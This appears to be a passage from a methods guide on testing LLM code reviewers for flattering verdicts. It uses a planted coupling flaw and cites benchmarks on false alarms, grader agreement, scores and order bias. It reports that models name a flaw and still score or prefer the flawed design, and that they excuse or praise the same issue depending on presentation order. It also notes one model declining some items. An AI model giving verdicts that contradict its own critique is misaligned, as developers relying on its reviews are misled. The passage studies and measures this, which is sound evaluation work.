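Suppose two models each name the gateway flaw in 18 of 20 degraded variants. In the 20 clean variants, the first model names it once and the second names it 15 times. The gap between the degraded and clean rates is 85 percentage points for the first model and 15 for the second. The second model usually names the flaw whether or not it is present, so its 18 catches are weak evidence that it can read a design.

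Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a model that behaved almost exactly like this. They had models check whether answers about internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace, cited a document that was still in force on a given date. In a pilot run, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 citations of replaced documents, a rate that looked comparable to that of the leading models. But it also objected to 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents at a date before their replacement, when the citations were correct.

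The clean variant needs the same reason-based scoring as the degraded one. Shah and colleagues had models pick a reason for each objection from a fixed list. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 correct answers that cited the newer document. None of those objections said that the document was out of date, so none was a relevant false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22, also never for that reason. Shah and colleagues suspect that the form of the question provoked the irrelevant objections, though they didn't test this.

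Counting any objection as a catch can also inflate the catch rate. In the pilot, Gemini objected to all 24 faulty answers when it was given only the citation, without the text of either document, but it gave the right reason for only 11.

A thorough reviewer will complain about declined cards in both variants. If every complaint about the clean variant counted as a false alarm, better reviewers would look worse. The tester should therefore count as false alarms only claims that the clean order service creates its own gateway. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026), a study of cryptographic hardware, uses a slightly broader rule and counts any claimed flaw of a known class. Its reviewers raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 sessions on clean code.

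False alarms can be easy to miss because critiques of the two variants may look alike. Yang and colleagues report that models often wrote nearly identical findings for a vulnerable change and its repaired version. Their grader checks whether the flaw is still present in the code and rejects the finding if it isn't. That works for counting catches, but to count false alarms, the tester needs to know how often a reviewer claims the flaw is present in repaired code. The grader should therefore record the claim whether or not it is true, since the tester already knows which variant was reviewed.

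The comparison would be stricter with a third piece of code, the line that creates a gateway and passes it to the clean order service. Some part of the program has to do this, perhaps with `new OrderService(new CardGateway())` in the start-up code, and the design puts the choice of provider there. A model that also objects to this line may be reacting to the word `new`.

The 20 pairs in the example must also all be different, because repeating a review shows how stable a model is on that code but little about how it performs on other code. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran each review set-up three times on each. One set-up found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating the runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017, which most researchers would call significant. But runs on the same code tended to succeed or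 fail together, and when Kwon used the eight pieces of code as the units of analysis, the p-value rose to 0.0625.

### Long lists of complaints

A model can also name the planted flaw by listing many complaints. Suppose a model picks complaints at random from a list of 20 common design problems, including the planted flaw, a class that creates its own dependencies. A critique with five complaints would include the flaw 25% of the time, and one with 15 would include it 75% of the time. Comparing critiques of the flawed and clean variants would reveal the guessing, because the model would raise the complaint equally often on both, but a developer would still have to read all 15 complaints.

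In the security results, the share of vulnerabilities found rose and fell with the number of findings reported, although the models there were presumably not guessing. Yang and colleagues tested two harnesses, programs that steer a model through a security review. Anthropic's harness raised the share of vulnerabilities found by 7.7 percentage points, but it also produced more findings to read and cost more. OpenAI's lowered the share by 8.3 points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing.

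The usual correction is precision, the share of complaints that are correct. If only the planted flaw counts as correct, a critique with ten complaints can't score above 0.1, even if the other nine are fair. *SWE-PRBench* avoids this with three labels. A comment is confirmed if it matches a human comment, plausible if it is factually correct but matches none, and fabricated if it is false or refers to code that the model never saw. Plausible comments carry no penalty. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (2025) similarly separates describing the known issue from raising a real issue. For the order service, the complaint about declined cards would be plausible, and a complaint about a database connection would be fabricated because the service doesn't have one. The precision formula in *EnGRICH* would penalize neither complaint, since it counts only misstated key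 points as errors.

A review system can raise its precision by deleting doubtful complaints. Kwon points out that readers can't tell from the published figure how many real findings were deleted too. A system that reports only its highest-confidence complaints might reach perfect precision and never mention the gateway. Precision is therefore informative only alongside the share of planted flaws that the model named.

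Capping the number of complaints treats long and short critiques more equally. When Wang and colleagues evaluate models, they require a list of fixed length, such as the five most important reasons. Yang and colleagues also report how often the first finding is the right one, which represents a developer who reads only that finding. Scoring by rank can give a smoother measure. As part of a training signal, Wang and colleagues use average precision, which rewards correct reasons more when they come earlier in the list. With one planted flaw and each complaint graded as simply right or wrong, average precision is 1 divided by the position of the right complaint: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth.

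If the prompt asks for exactly five complaints, a model that finds only one problem has to invent four more. It's safer to ask for complaints in order of importance, with no set number, and then use the same reviews to count how often the planted flaw appears first, in the first five, and anywhere.

### Errors by the grader

Most testers can't grade hundreds of critiques by hand, so they usually use a model as the grader, and it makes mistakes. The direction of those mistakes matters as much as their number. If the reviewing model rates a flawed design 9 out of 10 and the grader credits a generic remark about coupling, the tester records that the model named the flaw but gave a flattering verdict, when it may not have noticed the flaw at all. If the grader rejects a correct but unusual description of the flaw, the tester records a real case of flattery as an ordinary miss.

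Li, Liu and colleagues checked their grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, against one human annotator on 120 explanations. Both accepted 42, both rejected 68, and they disagreed on 10, so raw agreement was 91.7%. The grader accepted 35% of the explanations and the annotator accepted 43.3%, so they would agree 0.35 × 0.433 + 0.65 × 0.567 = 52% of the time by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (0.917 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.83.

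In all 10 disagreements, the grader rejected an explanation that the annotator accepted. In six of them, the planted error was that the answer left out an important condition. Design flaws may cause the same trouble, because a critique can describe the gateway problem as a call to `new CardGateway()` or as a missing constructor parameter. The rubric's paraphrases should cover both.

The grader's error rate also varied across the tested models. The grader agreed with the annotator on all 29 explanations by two Gemini models but on only 12 of 17 by Claude Haiku 4.5. These samples are small, but a difference in how often two models name the flaw could partly reflect how well the grader handles each model's writing style.

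Swapping the grader is an easy check, but it can make a grader look more reliable than it is. When Wang and colleagues replaced their grader with a stronger model, the tested models' scores barely changed, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would mean one set of scores predicts the other perfectly). Those scores are averages over many explanations, and two graders can produce the same average while disagreeing about individual cases. A test of flattery compares each critique with its own verdict, so the individual grades have to be right.

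Yang and colleagues compared two models' individual grades on 2,143 reports and found that they agreed on 96.9%. They examined 25 of the disagreements by hand and sided with the main grader in 21. They also checked 25 randomly chosen agreements and found both models right every time. That is encouraging, but a perfect result on 25 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 11% at 95% confidence.

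Blinding keeps other information from influencing the grade. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agreement was probably higher because their annotator could see the model's grades. For the order service, graders shouldn't see one another's grades, the name of the reviewing model or the verdict. Hiding the verdict matters most, because a 9 at the end of a review can make the objection above it look like a passing remark. Graders also shouldn't know which variant the critique describes, although critiques that quote the code will often reveal it.

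Two developers can then grade a sample independently under the same conditions, and a third can settle their disagreements. A random sample may contain few difficult cases. Li, Liu and colleagues included all 78 explanations that their grader had rejected and added 42 that it had accepted. Because rejections were much rarer in ordinary use, they reweighted the results, which raised the estimated agreement from 91.7% to 98.6%. A tester who oversamples hard cases should report both the raw and reweighted figures.

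Human grades need checking as well. Kwon discarded an early round of hand-scoring after finding that it had counted six claims in four empty reviews. The replacement grader had to pass a test on 12 real and 12 made-up claims about code. It kept 11 of the real claims and rejected all the made-up ones. For the order service, a similar test could include the four sample critiques, the complaint about a connection for every order, some praise for the hard-wired gateway and an empty review. A grader that gets any of these wrong needs a clearer rubric before grading real critiques.

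## How often models name design flaws without being told what to look for

With a rubric and a reliable grader, the tester can count how often a model names the gateway flaw. The count depends heavily on how much the request reveals about the flaw, as three requests about the degraded order service show.

| Task | Example request | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a stated flaw | "Does `OrderService` create its own payment gateway?" | Read one line and answer yes or no |
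| Find a flaw of a stated kind | "Which classes here are tightly coupled?" | Search the code for one kind of flaw |
| Open review | "Review this code." | Search for flaws of any kind and decide which are worth mentioning |

Testing whether a model's verdict matches the flaws it names requires open review, where the model isn't told what to look for. Confirming a flaw when asked about it is weak evidence that the model would find the flaw in open review, because most of a reviewer's work is choosing which class and topic to examine, and the question has already specified both. A model can also answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing.

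An experiment by Liu and colleagues, summarised by Saad and colleagues, suggests how much a more specific request can help. The researchers asked models to find the opportunities for 180 real refactorings. With generic prompts, ChatGPT found 15.6% and Gemini 3.9%. ChatGPT's rate rose to 86.7% when the researchers specified the subcategory of refactoring and narrowed the code to search. Because they made both changes together, the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from naming the kind of flaw.

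### Less guidance, lower scores

Saad and colleagues varied the guidance more systematically, using code in which they had planted coupling and cohesion flaws. They tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

At the first level, verification, the model received pairs of classes and classified each pair as tightly coupled or not. At the second, guided generation, it received one class and listed every class tightly coupled to it. At the third, open-ended generation, it received only the code and listed all the tightly coupled pairs. The cohesion tasks applied the same three levels to methods. The model judged whether two methods belonged together, found the other methods that belonged with a given one, and sorted all the methods of a class into groups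 by responsibility. Even at the third level, the model is told what to look for, so that level belongs in the middle row of the table above.

For most tasks the score is F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of all correct items that the model reported. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the code has four tightly coupled pairs and a model lists five, three of them correct, precision is 3/5 (0.6), recall is 3/4 (0.75) and F1 is 0.67.

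Sorting methods into groups needs a different measure, the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index is the share of method pairs for which two groupings agree on whether the pair belongs together. The adjusted version corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than random. Suppose a class has three methods for orders and three for pictures, and a model puts one picture method with the orders. It is right about 10 of the 15 pairs, or 0.667. The expected agreement for random groups of the same sizes is 0.507, so the adjusted index is (0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or 0.32. In a small class, one misplaced method can therefore lower the index a lot.

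These are the results with little unrelated code present, averaged over the three ways of planting coupling:

| Task | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, verification (F1) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Coupling, guided (F1) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Coupling, open-ended (F1) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Cohesion, verification (F1) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cohesion, guided (F1) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
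| Cohesion, open-ended (adjusted Rand index) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The 70B model's score for coupling fell from 0.90 (0.89 in the paper's introduction) to 0.61 as guidance was withdrawn. Its lead over the 14B model shrank from 11 points to 2, so an easy task alone would have overstated how much the larger model helps on harder ones.

Part of the fall may come from the scoring. If half of the listed pairs were tightly coupled, a model that always answered yes would get an F1 of 0.67 on verification, while one that listed every possible pair in a large codebase would score close to zero. But guessing can't explain the result Saad and colleagues got when they added unrelated code without changing the task.

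### Unrelated code makes coupling harder to find

The prompts for the coupling tasks also included distractor classes unrelated to the coupled ones. As distractors rose from 10% to 90% of the classes in the prompt, the 70B model's open-ended F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.27. (The 0.59 comes from this noise experiment, and the 0.61 from the baseline table.) The smaller models ended at 0.24 and 0.22. Guidance reduced the effect on the 70B model, whose F1 stayed above 0.70 until the highest noise levels, but the 32B model still fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on the guided task.

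The models' written reasoning suggests why. They usually mentioned over 90% of the classes they were given in the verification and guided tasks, but the 70B model mentioned only about 61% in the open-ended task with the most distractors. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of classes, from 45 pairs for 10 classes to 190 for 20. In a sample of 20 traces, the models recognised that they should go through the classes one by one but didn't keep doing so as the code grew. Checking each class's field declarations and constructor for the name of a concrete class would have been enough, without comparing every pair. Saad and colleagues note that the planted flaws followed a simple pattern, which the models don't appear to have used.

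Performance on cohesion held up better. The 70B model's verification score stayed at about 0.83 whether the class contained methods from one foreign class or nine, and guided scores barely moved. A model can decide whether two methods belong together by looking at the fields they use and the methods they call, and adding more unrelated methods doesn't change that evidence. But when the models had to sort the whole class, the 70B model's adjusted Rand index fell from 0.44 to 0.25, even though the models wrote longer reasoning as the class became less cohesive. The share of methods they mentioned also fell, from about 88% to 75% for the 70B model.

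The two flaws are hard to compare because adding distractor classes leaves a coupling flaw unchanged, while each added foreign class makes a cohesion flaw worse. The results therefore don't show that models would identify low cohesion in a large codebase more often than coupling. They do show that a model that identifies a hard-wired gateway in a two-class design may not mention it in a forty-class design.

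### Nine code smells, each named in the prompt

In *Beyond Strict Rules*, Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of flaws in real code. They took 268 candidates for nine code smells from 30 Java projects and gave them to GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 (70B), and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Each prompt named the smell and asked four guiding questions about it, so the task was close to confirming a stated flaw. For a large class, for example, the questions covered its complexity, cohesion and use of other classes' data.

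The correct answers came from 76 final-year computer science students, whom the paper calls developers. After a one-hour lecture, they rated candidates from 1 (definitely not a smell) to 5 (definitely a smell). At least two people rated each candidate, and an average above 3 counted as a smell.

The published F1 scores are high for several smells, but most candidates for those smells were positive. A reviewer that always answered yes would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of positive candidates. The last column gives that reviewer's F1.

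| Smell | Candidates judged to have it | F1 of the four models | F1 for always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data class (mostly fields, little behaviour) | 17 of 29 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.74 |
| Large class | 20 of 30 | 0.63–0.88 | 0.80 |
| Long method | 25 of 30 | 0.67–0.87 | 0.91 |
| Intensive coupling (heavy use of a few classes) | 19 of 30 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.78 |
| Dispersed coupling (light use of many classes) | 18 of 30 | 0.43–0.72 | 0.75 |
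| Feature envy | 16 of 29 | 0.11–0.71 | 0.71 |
| Long parameter list | 16 of 30 | 0.48–0.67 | 0.70 |
| Shotgun surgery | 16 of 30 | 0.00–0.63 | 0.70 |
| Refused bequest (a subclass that ignores or overrides most of what it inherits) | 10 of 30 | 0.15–0.38 | 0.50 |

On six of the nine smells, no model scored noticeably better than answering yes every time. F1 doesn't count clean code that a model correctly passes, so these models may still tell good code from bad to some degree. Souza and colleagues conclude that models perform strongly on long methods, but the best score of 0.87 is weak support because 25 of the 30 candidates were positive. The evidence is better for data classes, where all four models beat answering yes every time.

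Some of the misses are also debatable. The students and the static analysis tools (programs that check code against fixed rules) flagged one sample for a long parameter list, but every model passed it. The sample consists of two method declarations, the first of which takes four parameters. Another miss was a Jenkins class that extends Java's standard output stream to handle lines of text. The raters considered the inheritance a poor fit, but the class implements the expected stream operations, and an experienced reviewer might accept it. Low agreement with lightly trained raters can mean that a model overlooked a flaw or that it set a different threshold for what counts as one.

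### Checking code against a recorded decision

Some teams write down their design choices, which gives a reviewer a firmer standard than a general idea of good design. An architectural decision record is a short document describing a choice, its context and its consequences. If the shop recorded that every service must receive its payment gateway from outside, the degraded order service would break a written rule, and a model would only have to compare the code with that rule.

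In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could detect code that violates architectural decisions, using 980 decision records from 109 GitHub repositories. For each decision, a search retrieved the five most similar pieces of code. Marco-o1, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, then labelled the code as compliant, non-compliant or insufficient to answer. Three other small open models, the largest with 14.8 billion parameters, reviewed its answer and gave their own.

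On 305 decisions that people checked by hand, the four models' accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. They caught 77% to 92% of the violations. Three of them recognised only 64% to 69% of the decisions that couldn't be judged from the code. The fourth, Llama 3.1, recognised 92% of these, but it also marked many decisions as impossible to judge when the code was enough to judge them.

These figures are high for small models, largely because of the task. The model received the rule to check and a handful of relevant snippets instead of a repository. The three reviewing models also received Marco-o1's conclusion, so their accuracy isn't fully independent of it. Under the instructions, a decision counted as violated if the snippets showed no trace of it, so a poor search could look like a design violation.

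Su and colleagues also classified the 92 checked cases in which models were wrong. Of these, 39 involved decisions about infrastructure and deployment, 24 involved broad principles and 16 involved interactions between modules. They don't report how many decisions of each kind the models judged correctly, so deployment decisions may top the list partly because they are common. In 26 of the 92 cases, the models lacked context that the code didn't contain. In 41, they misread the meaning or logic of the decision, for example by treating partial compliance as full compliance.

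### Design trade-offs in the Linux kernel

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DesignReviewBench, the benchmark closest to an open review of design and the one that tests the newest models. Linux developers propose changes as series of patches and discuss them on public mailing lists. The benchmark draws on discussions of memory management between January 2025 and August 2026, and has 72 patch series and 79 design trade-offs that human reviewers had raised. Zhou and colleagues kept a trade-off only if the merged version differed meaningfully from the original design in that respect. This is some evidence that the objection mattered, although nobody planted the flaws and there are no clean variants.

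In one patch they describe, the patch's author cleared a large block of memory with a fast function. A reviewer suggested another function, which clears the block in parts and lets the processor do other work in between. Both are correct, but the better choice depends on how the kernel is configured, so a reviewer has to know that the alternative exists and when it matters.

The agents could inspect the whole codebase as it stood at the time. Their instructions asked for design tensions or trade-offs without specifying a kind. That is a weaker hint than a prompt about coupling but a stronger one than "Review this code." Three models graded each finding against the reference as an exact match (1), a partial match (0.5) or a miss (0), and their average scores closely matched those of two human graders on 100 sampled pairs.

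| Review system, all using GPT-5.6 Luna | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, a general coding agent | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.173 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 0.173 | 0.272 | 0.211 |
| OpenCodeReview, a specialised reviewer | 0.087 | 0.274 | 0.132 |
| Sashiko, the Linux Foundation's kernel reviewer | 0.151 | 0.363 | 0.213 |
| DesignLore, the system that Zhou and colleagues built | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.259 |

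Sashiko's recall of 0.363 isn't the share of trade-offs it found, because partial answers earn half a point. The precision figures probably understate the quality of the reviews, since a sound objection that no human had raised counts as incorrect. Even so, the agents evidently failed to characterise most of the concerns that led developers to change the design.

DesignLore adds a library of decisions from older mailing-list discussions, which the agent uses to list possible concerns before checking each against the code. When Zhou and colleagues removed the planning and checking steps but kept the library, recall was 0.207, below the 0.236 OpenCode achieved without a library. The full system may help by turning part of an open search into specific questions, which the models in Saad and colleagues' study also handled better.

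Recall also varied by model. With Sashiko's workflow, it was 0.228 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.357 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.509 for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash was also used to help select the benchmark's trade-offs and as one of the three graders, so its lead needs confirmation from people or from models that weren't used to build or grade the benchmark. In a smaller comparison, DesignLore raised Claude Sonnet 5's F1 by only 3.9% in relative terms. The newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were used only as graders and annotators, so the benchmark doesn't show how well they would review.

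### Open review of ordinary pull requests

Experiments with fully open review usually mix design with other concerns. In *SWR-Bench*, which used 2025 models, the best system, a prompt-based reviewer running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23% of all the changes that human reviewers had prompted, but 41% of the functional ones, such as fixes to logic errors. Functional changes made up 31.8% of the benchmark, which implies that the system found about 15% of the rest: (0.232 − 0.318 × 0.407) / 0.682. The rest includes documentation and style changes, so 15% isn't a detection rate for design flaws, but it does suggest that a model will raise other concerns less often than it finds bugs.

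Models also miss many bugs in open review. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest agent detected only about a third of known defects. If models name few design flaws, that may be partly because problems of any kind are hard to find in a large change.

In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured whether a review leads to the right repair. They turned human review comments into automated tests, had a coding agent revise each pull request according to a model's review, and ran the tests on the result. Claude Code, Codex, Devin and the open-source PR-Agent together solved about 40% of the tasks. In one case, Claude Code correctly objected that a database field limited text to 200 characters, but its review failed the test because it suggested a higher limit, while the human reviewer had asked for a field type without one.

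The method could work for the order service. A tester could have an agent revise the degraded variant according to the critique, then check whether a test can supply a stand-in gateway as an argument. But the agent might repair the design without help from the critique, so the tester would also have to run the agent with an empty review for comparison.

### Flaws whose evidence lies in another file

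Models most readily name flaws that are visible in the code in front of them. A reader can see a data class's fields and lack of behaviour in one place, but the evidence for shotgun surgery is the number of other files that a future change would touch. Souza and colleagues gave the models the surrounding class as context for method-level smells. That context can't show how far such a change would spread, so the low scores there may reflect missing evidence as much as weak judgement.

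Even with the whole codebase, the agents in DesignReviewBench missed much of what reviewers raised. For the memory-clearing patch, the relevant facts were spread across the kernel's configuration and an earlier discussion of a different change.

The gateway flaw should be among the easier ones to spot, since `new CardGateway()` is visible in a short class. But the evidence of how much it matters, such as a plan to add a second payment provider, is outside the class. In an open review, a model might therefore notice the line and leave it out as unimportant, and the critique would look the same as if the model had overlooked it.

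None of these experiments measures how often a model names a single planted design flaw in open review, so testers have to measure the rate for their own model. If an open review misses the gateway, the tester can put the other two requests from the opening table to the same model in fresh conversations. If the model finds the flaw when asked about coupling, it can recognise the flaw but either didn't look for it or didn't mention it in the open review. If it can't confirm the flaw even when the question describes it, it probably doesn't understand the design. The tester should ask the same questions about the clean variant, to catch a model that simply agrees. The tester should also keep these follow-up answers out of the main result, because asking about the gateway suggests that it matters, which could lower the verdict.

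## Asking for the verdict as a score, an approval or a preference

The tester counts how often critiques name the gateway flaw and compares that count with the model's verdict. A model that has just described the flaw may give a different verdict depending on whether the tester asks for a score out of ten, a decision on whether to merge, or a choice between the two order services.

### Scores and the score drop

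To measure a score drop, the tester has the model review and score each variant in a separate conversation. Scores vary from run to run, so it is better to repeat each review, average each variant's scores, and subtract the degraded variant's average from the clean one's. If the clean order service gets 9, 9 and 8 and the degraded one gets 8, 9 and 7, the averages are 8.67 and 8, a score drop of 0.67. A negative drop means the model scored the worse design higher.

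Whether a drop in score is large depends on how much of the scale the model uses. A drop of 0.67 is large if the model gives almost all competent code an 8 or a 9, but small if it regularly uses everything from 3 to 10. Scores that cluster near the top also produce ties, and a finer scale may not remove them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to chat prompts from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores in 66.5% of comparisons between similar answers.

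In many of those ties, the model still had a preference. Landesberg took 7,000 pairs of answers and asked GPT-5 directly which was better, with a tie allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 nearly always chose one, and its accuracy was 78.5%. The experiment didn't involve code, but it shows that two 9s for the order services don't prove that the model considers them equally good.

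General agreement with human scores doesn't prove that a model can tell two similar designs apart. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from predicting which prompts tended to get good answers. Similarly, a model could score tidy projects above messy ones and still miss the difference between two versions of one class.

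Small edits to code seem to cause this problem too. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to score code did well on solutions written by other models but could not tell correct solutions from slightly altered ones. The probability a model assigned to the text of the code separated those pairs consistently, although it worked less well on the generated solutions. So a model's score can miss a difference that its probabilities reflect. The study concerned correctness, and probability may be less useful for design, since a design flaw such as `new CardGateway()` can be ordinary Java.

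A tester can make scores easier to interpret by defining them. Ebadian and colleagues had models score research plans from 0 to 100 and described each range. A plan with only minor gaps was to score between 70 and 89, and one with at least one substantial threat to its validity between 30 and 49. For the order service, the tester might define 9 as "nothing needs to change" and 6 as "fix before adding features". A critique that calls for a different constructor before the next feature would then contradict a 9.

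### Approvals depend on the threshold

An approval reduces the verdict to two outcomes. *AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge code, criticises pass/fail labels as too coarse. Suppose a model would score the clean order service 9 and the degraded one 7, and approves anything from 7 up. It approves both, which hides the two-point drop. If it would score them 7 and 6, it approves only the clean one, even though the drop is just one point. Comparing the two decisions therefore reveals little about how much weight the model gave the flaw.

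With many pairs, the tester can compare approval rates. If a model approves 19 of 20 clean variants and 15 of 20 degraded ones, the flaws lowered the rate by 20 percentage points. This difference is analogous to a drop in score, but it only reflects flaws that change the verdict from approval to rejection.

A request for approval also has to specify whether the file is new or a replacement. Under Google's rule that a change should improve the overall health of the code, a reviewer could approve the degraded order service as a new file in a shop that had no way to take orders. If the same file replaced the clean order service, the rule would favour rejection, because the design would get worse. Asking about a replacement is stricter, but it also shows the model the better design, so the critique no longer comes from an open review.

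Adding "approve with comments" as a third option helps distinguish a lenient model from one that considers the gateway flaw real but minor, because the latter can then give a verdict that matches its critique. But a tester who wants to know what an automated pipeline would merge should use the pipeline's own request, even if it offers only two options.

### Preferences depend on the order of presentation

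To get a preference, the tester shows the model both variants and asks which design is better. Without the option of a tie, the model has to choose, but the order of the variants may partly influence its choice. The tester therefore asks twice, in fresh conversations, with the clean variant first in one and second in the other.

There are two common ways to count the answers. Per-order accuracy is the share of all answers that choose the clean variant. Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model chooses it both times. If N is the number of pairs, b the number the model gets right in both orders and s the number it gets right in only one, then:

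- per-order accuracy = (2b + s) / 2N
- both-orders accuracy = b / N

Suppose a tester has 20 versions of the order-service pair, each from a different shop. A model sees each pair in both orders and chooses the clean variant both times for 12 pairs, once for 6 and neither time for 2. Its per-order accuracy is (24 + 6) / 40, or 75%, and its both-orders accuracy is 12 / 20, or 60%. A model that guessed at random would score 50% per order and 25% on both orders, because the second measure requires two correct guesses per pair. A model that always chose the first variant would score 50% and 0%.

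Some researchers instead discard the pairs on which the answer changes with the order. That leaves 14 pairs here. The model got 12 of them right, or 86%, and chance is again 50%. The same answers can therefore give an accuracy of 60%, 75% or 86%.

When a model compares a single pair of designs, choosing the degraded variant in both presentation orders is much stronger evidence of a flattering verdict than choosing it once. If the choice changes with the order, the model has no stable preference between the two, and each design has benefited once from its position.

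Other details of the prompt can shift preferences. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept pairs of code samples fixed and added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or a hint that one sample was a refined version. Several cues biased models toward the sample the cue favoured, which raised accuracy when that sample was correct and lowered it when it wasn't. A distracting cue cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. The tester should therefore call the order services A and B, because "original" and "refactored" would be similar cues.

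Some models often don't give a usable preference. Zhao and colleagues found that a general-purpose Qwen model answered in the required format only about 44% of the time, compared with about 99% for a small Qwen model specialised in code. The tester should report missing verdicts, since the pairs that did get a verdict may be the easier ones.

### Research plans with one planted flaw

*Tampered ML* is the closest analogue to the order-service pairs, although it uses research plans instead of code. Ebadian and colleagues built 1,858 pairs from 981 machine learning papers. Each pair has a plan reconstructed from a published experiment and a copy with one planted flaw, such as an unfair comparison or the use of test data during tuning. The median plan is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2.0% of the text. The model sees both plans and, in one answer, explains its reasoning,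 chooses the one it judges sounder and states its confidence.

Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored about a percentage point higher, but it declined to answer 7.8% of the items, and the published figure uses Opus 5's answers for those. If refusals count as errors, Fable 5 scores 73.5%. Requiring a model to be right in both orders lowers the older Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from about 66% to 43%, because it was right in exactly one order on 871 pairs (47%). When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the original plan first.

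Ebadian and colleagues removed from the benchmark any pairs that a panel of models had already solved in both orders, so accuracy on an unfiltered set would probably be higher than these figures. Some of the remaining labels are doubtful, which also affects how far the figures generalise. Human reviewers judged 166 of 210 sampled pairs (79%) valid. Difficult pairs were overrepresented in the sample, and correcting for that gives the estimate of 86%, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%. Of the 79 sampled pairs that the three strongest models in the sampling panel had all failed, reviewers found only 52 valid. A tester who examines the order services with no score drop could likewise find that the most debatable flaws are concentrated among the apparent cases of flattery.

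### Right in one order, wrong in the other

A model that is right in only one order might have guessed. Ebadian and colleagues checked this by examining the answers in which such models chose the sound plan. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the model's choice and reasoning, along with a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning counted as catching the flaw only if it identified the altered element, what had changed and why that caused a problem.

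Opus 4.6's rationale met this standard in 801 of its 871 one-order successes (92.0%). In the other 70, the rationale discussed the right element but gave a different reason. Across the 19 models in the check, the rate was 85.5%. When GPT-5.2 regraded 80 of the rationales that had passed, it agreed on 73, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the grader.

This suggests that when a model's verdict flips with the order of the plans, the model has usually found the flaw in one order and still chosen the flawed plan in the other. The check covered only right answers, so it doesn't show how often the model also named the flaw in its wrong ones. But when Ebadian and colleagues read wrong answers, they found that models often raised the relevant issue and then excused it, for instance as standard practice. One model called the exclusion of failed runs a red flag in one order and praised it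 in the other.

The same thing could happen with the order services. If the clean variant comes first, a model might write that B "hard-codes its payment provider" and choose A. If the degraded variant comes first, it might write that A is "simple and self-contained" and choose A again. Each explanation supports its own verdict, so a tester would find the contradiction only by comparing the two answers.

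The 92.0% is also weak evidence about open review, because seeing two plans that differ in 2% of their text draws a model's attention to the altered sentence. Seeing two order services that differ in how they get their gateway would do the same. Ebadian and colleagues tested more explicit hints on 896 harder pairs. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more accurate when told that one plan contained a flaw, and more accurate again when also told the type of flaw.

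### Separate scores were less accurate than comparisons

For 1,000 of the pairs, Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each plan separately, three times. A pair counted as correct if the original plan had the higher average, and a tie earned half credit. Chance was therefore 50%, as it is for per-order accuracy. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than in direct comparison. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%. Opus 4.6 lost the least, which makes sense because separate scores can't depend on presentation order.

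*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that, for code, comparing answers directly worked better than scoring them separately. It used 5,352 pairs to test whether models could pick out the functionally correct solution, repair or unit test. As with the research plans, changing the order of the answers could substantially affect accuracy.

Scoring and comparison also succeed on different pairs. In Ebadian and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between a model's results on the two was only 0.17 to 0.26. So a model that prefers the clean order service whichever version it sees first may still give both versions the same score, and the tester can't use one result to predict the other.

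The tester should collect both scores and preferences. Scores belong in the main test because they come from reviews of one variant at a time and leave the critique open. Preferences, collected afterwards in fresh conversations, help explain why the flawed variant scored the same as the clean one. If the model chooses the clean variant whichever is shown first, it can tell the designs apart, but its scores didn't reflect the difference. If its choice changes with the order, the equal scores may reflect real indecision.

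### Models and developers prefer different code

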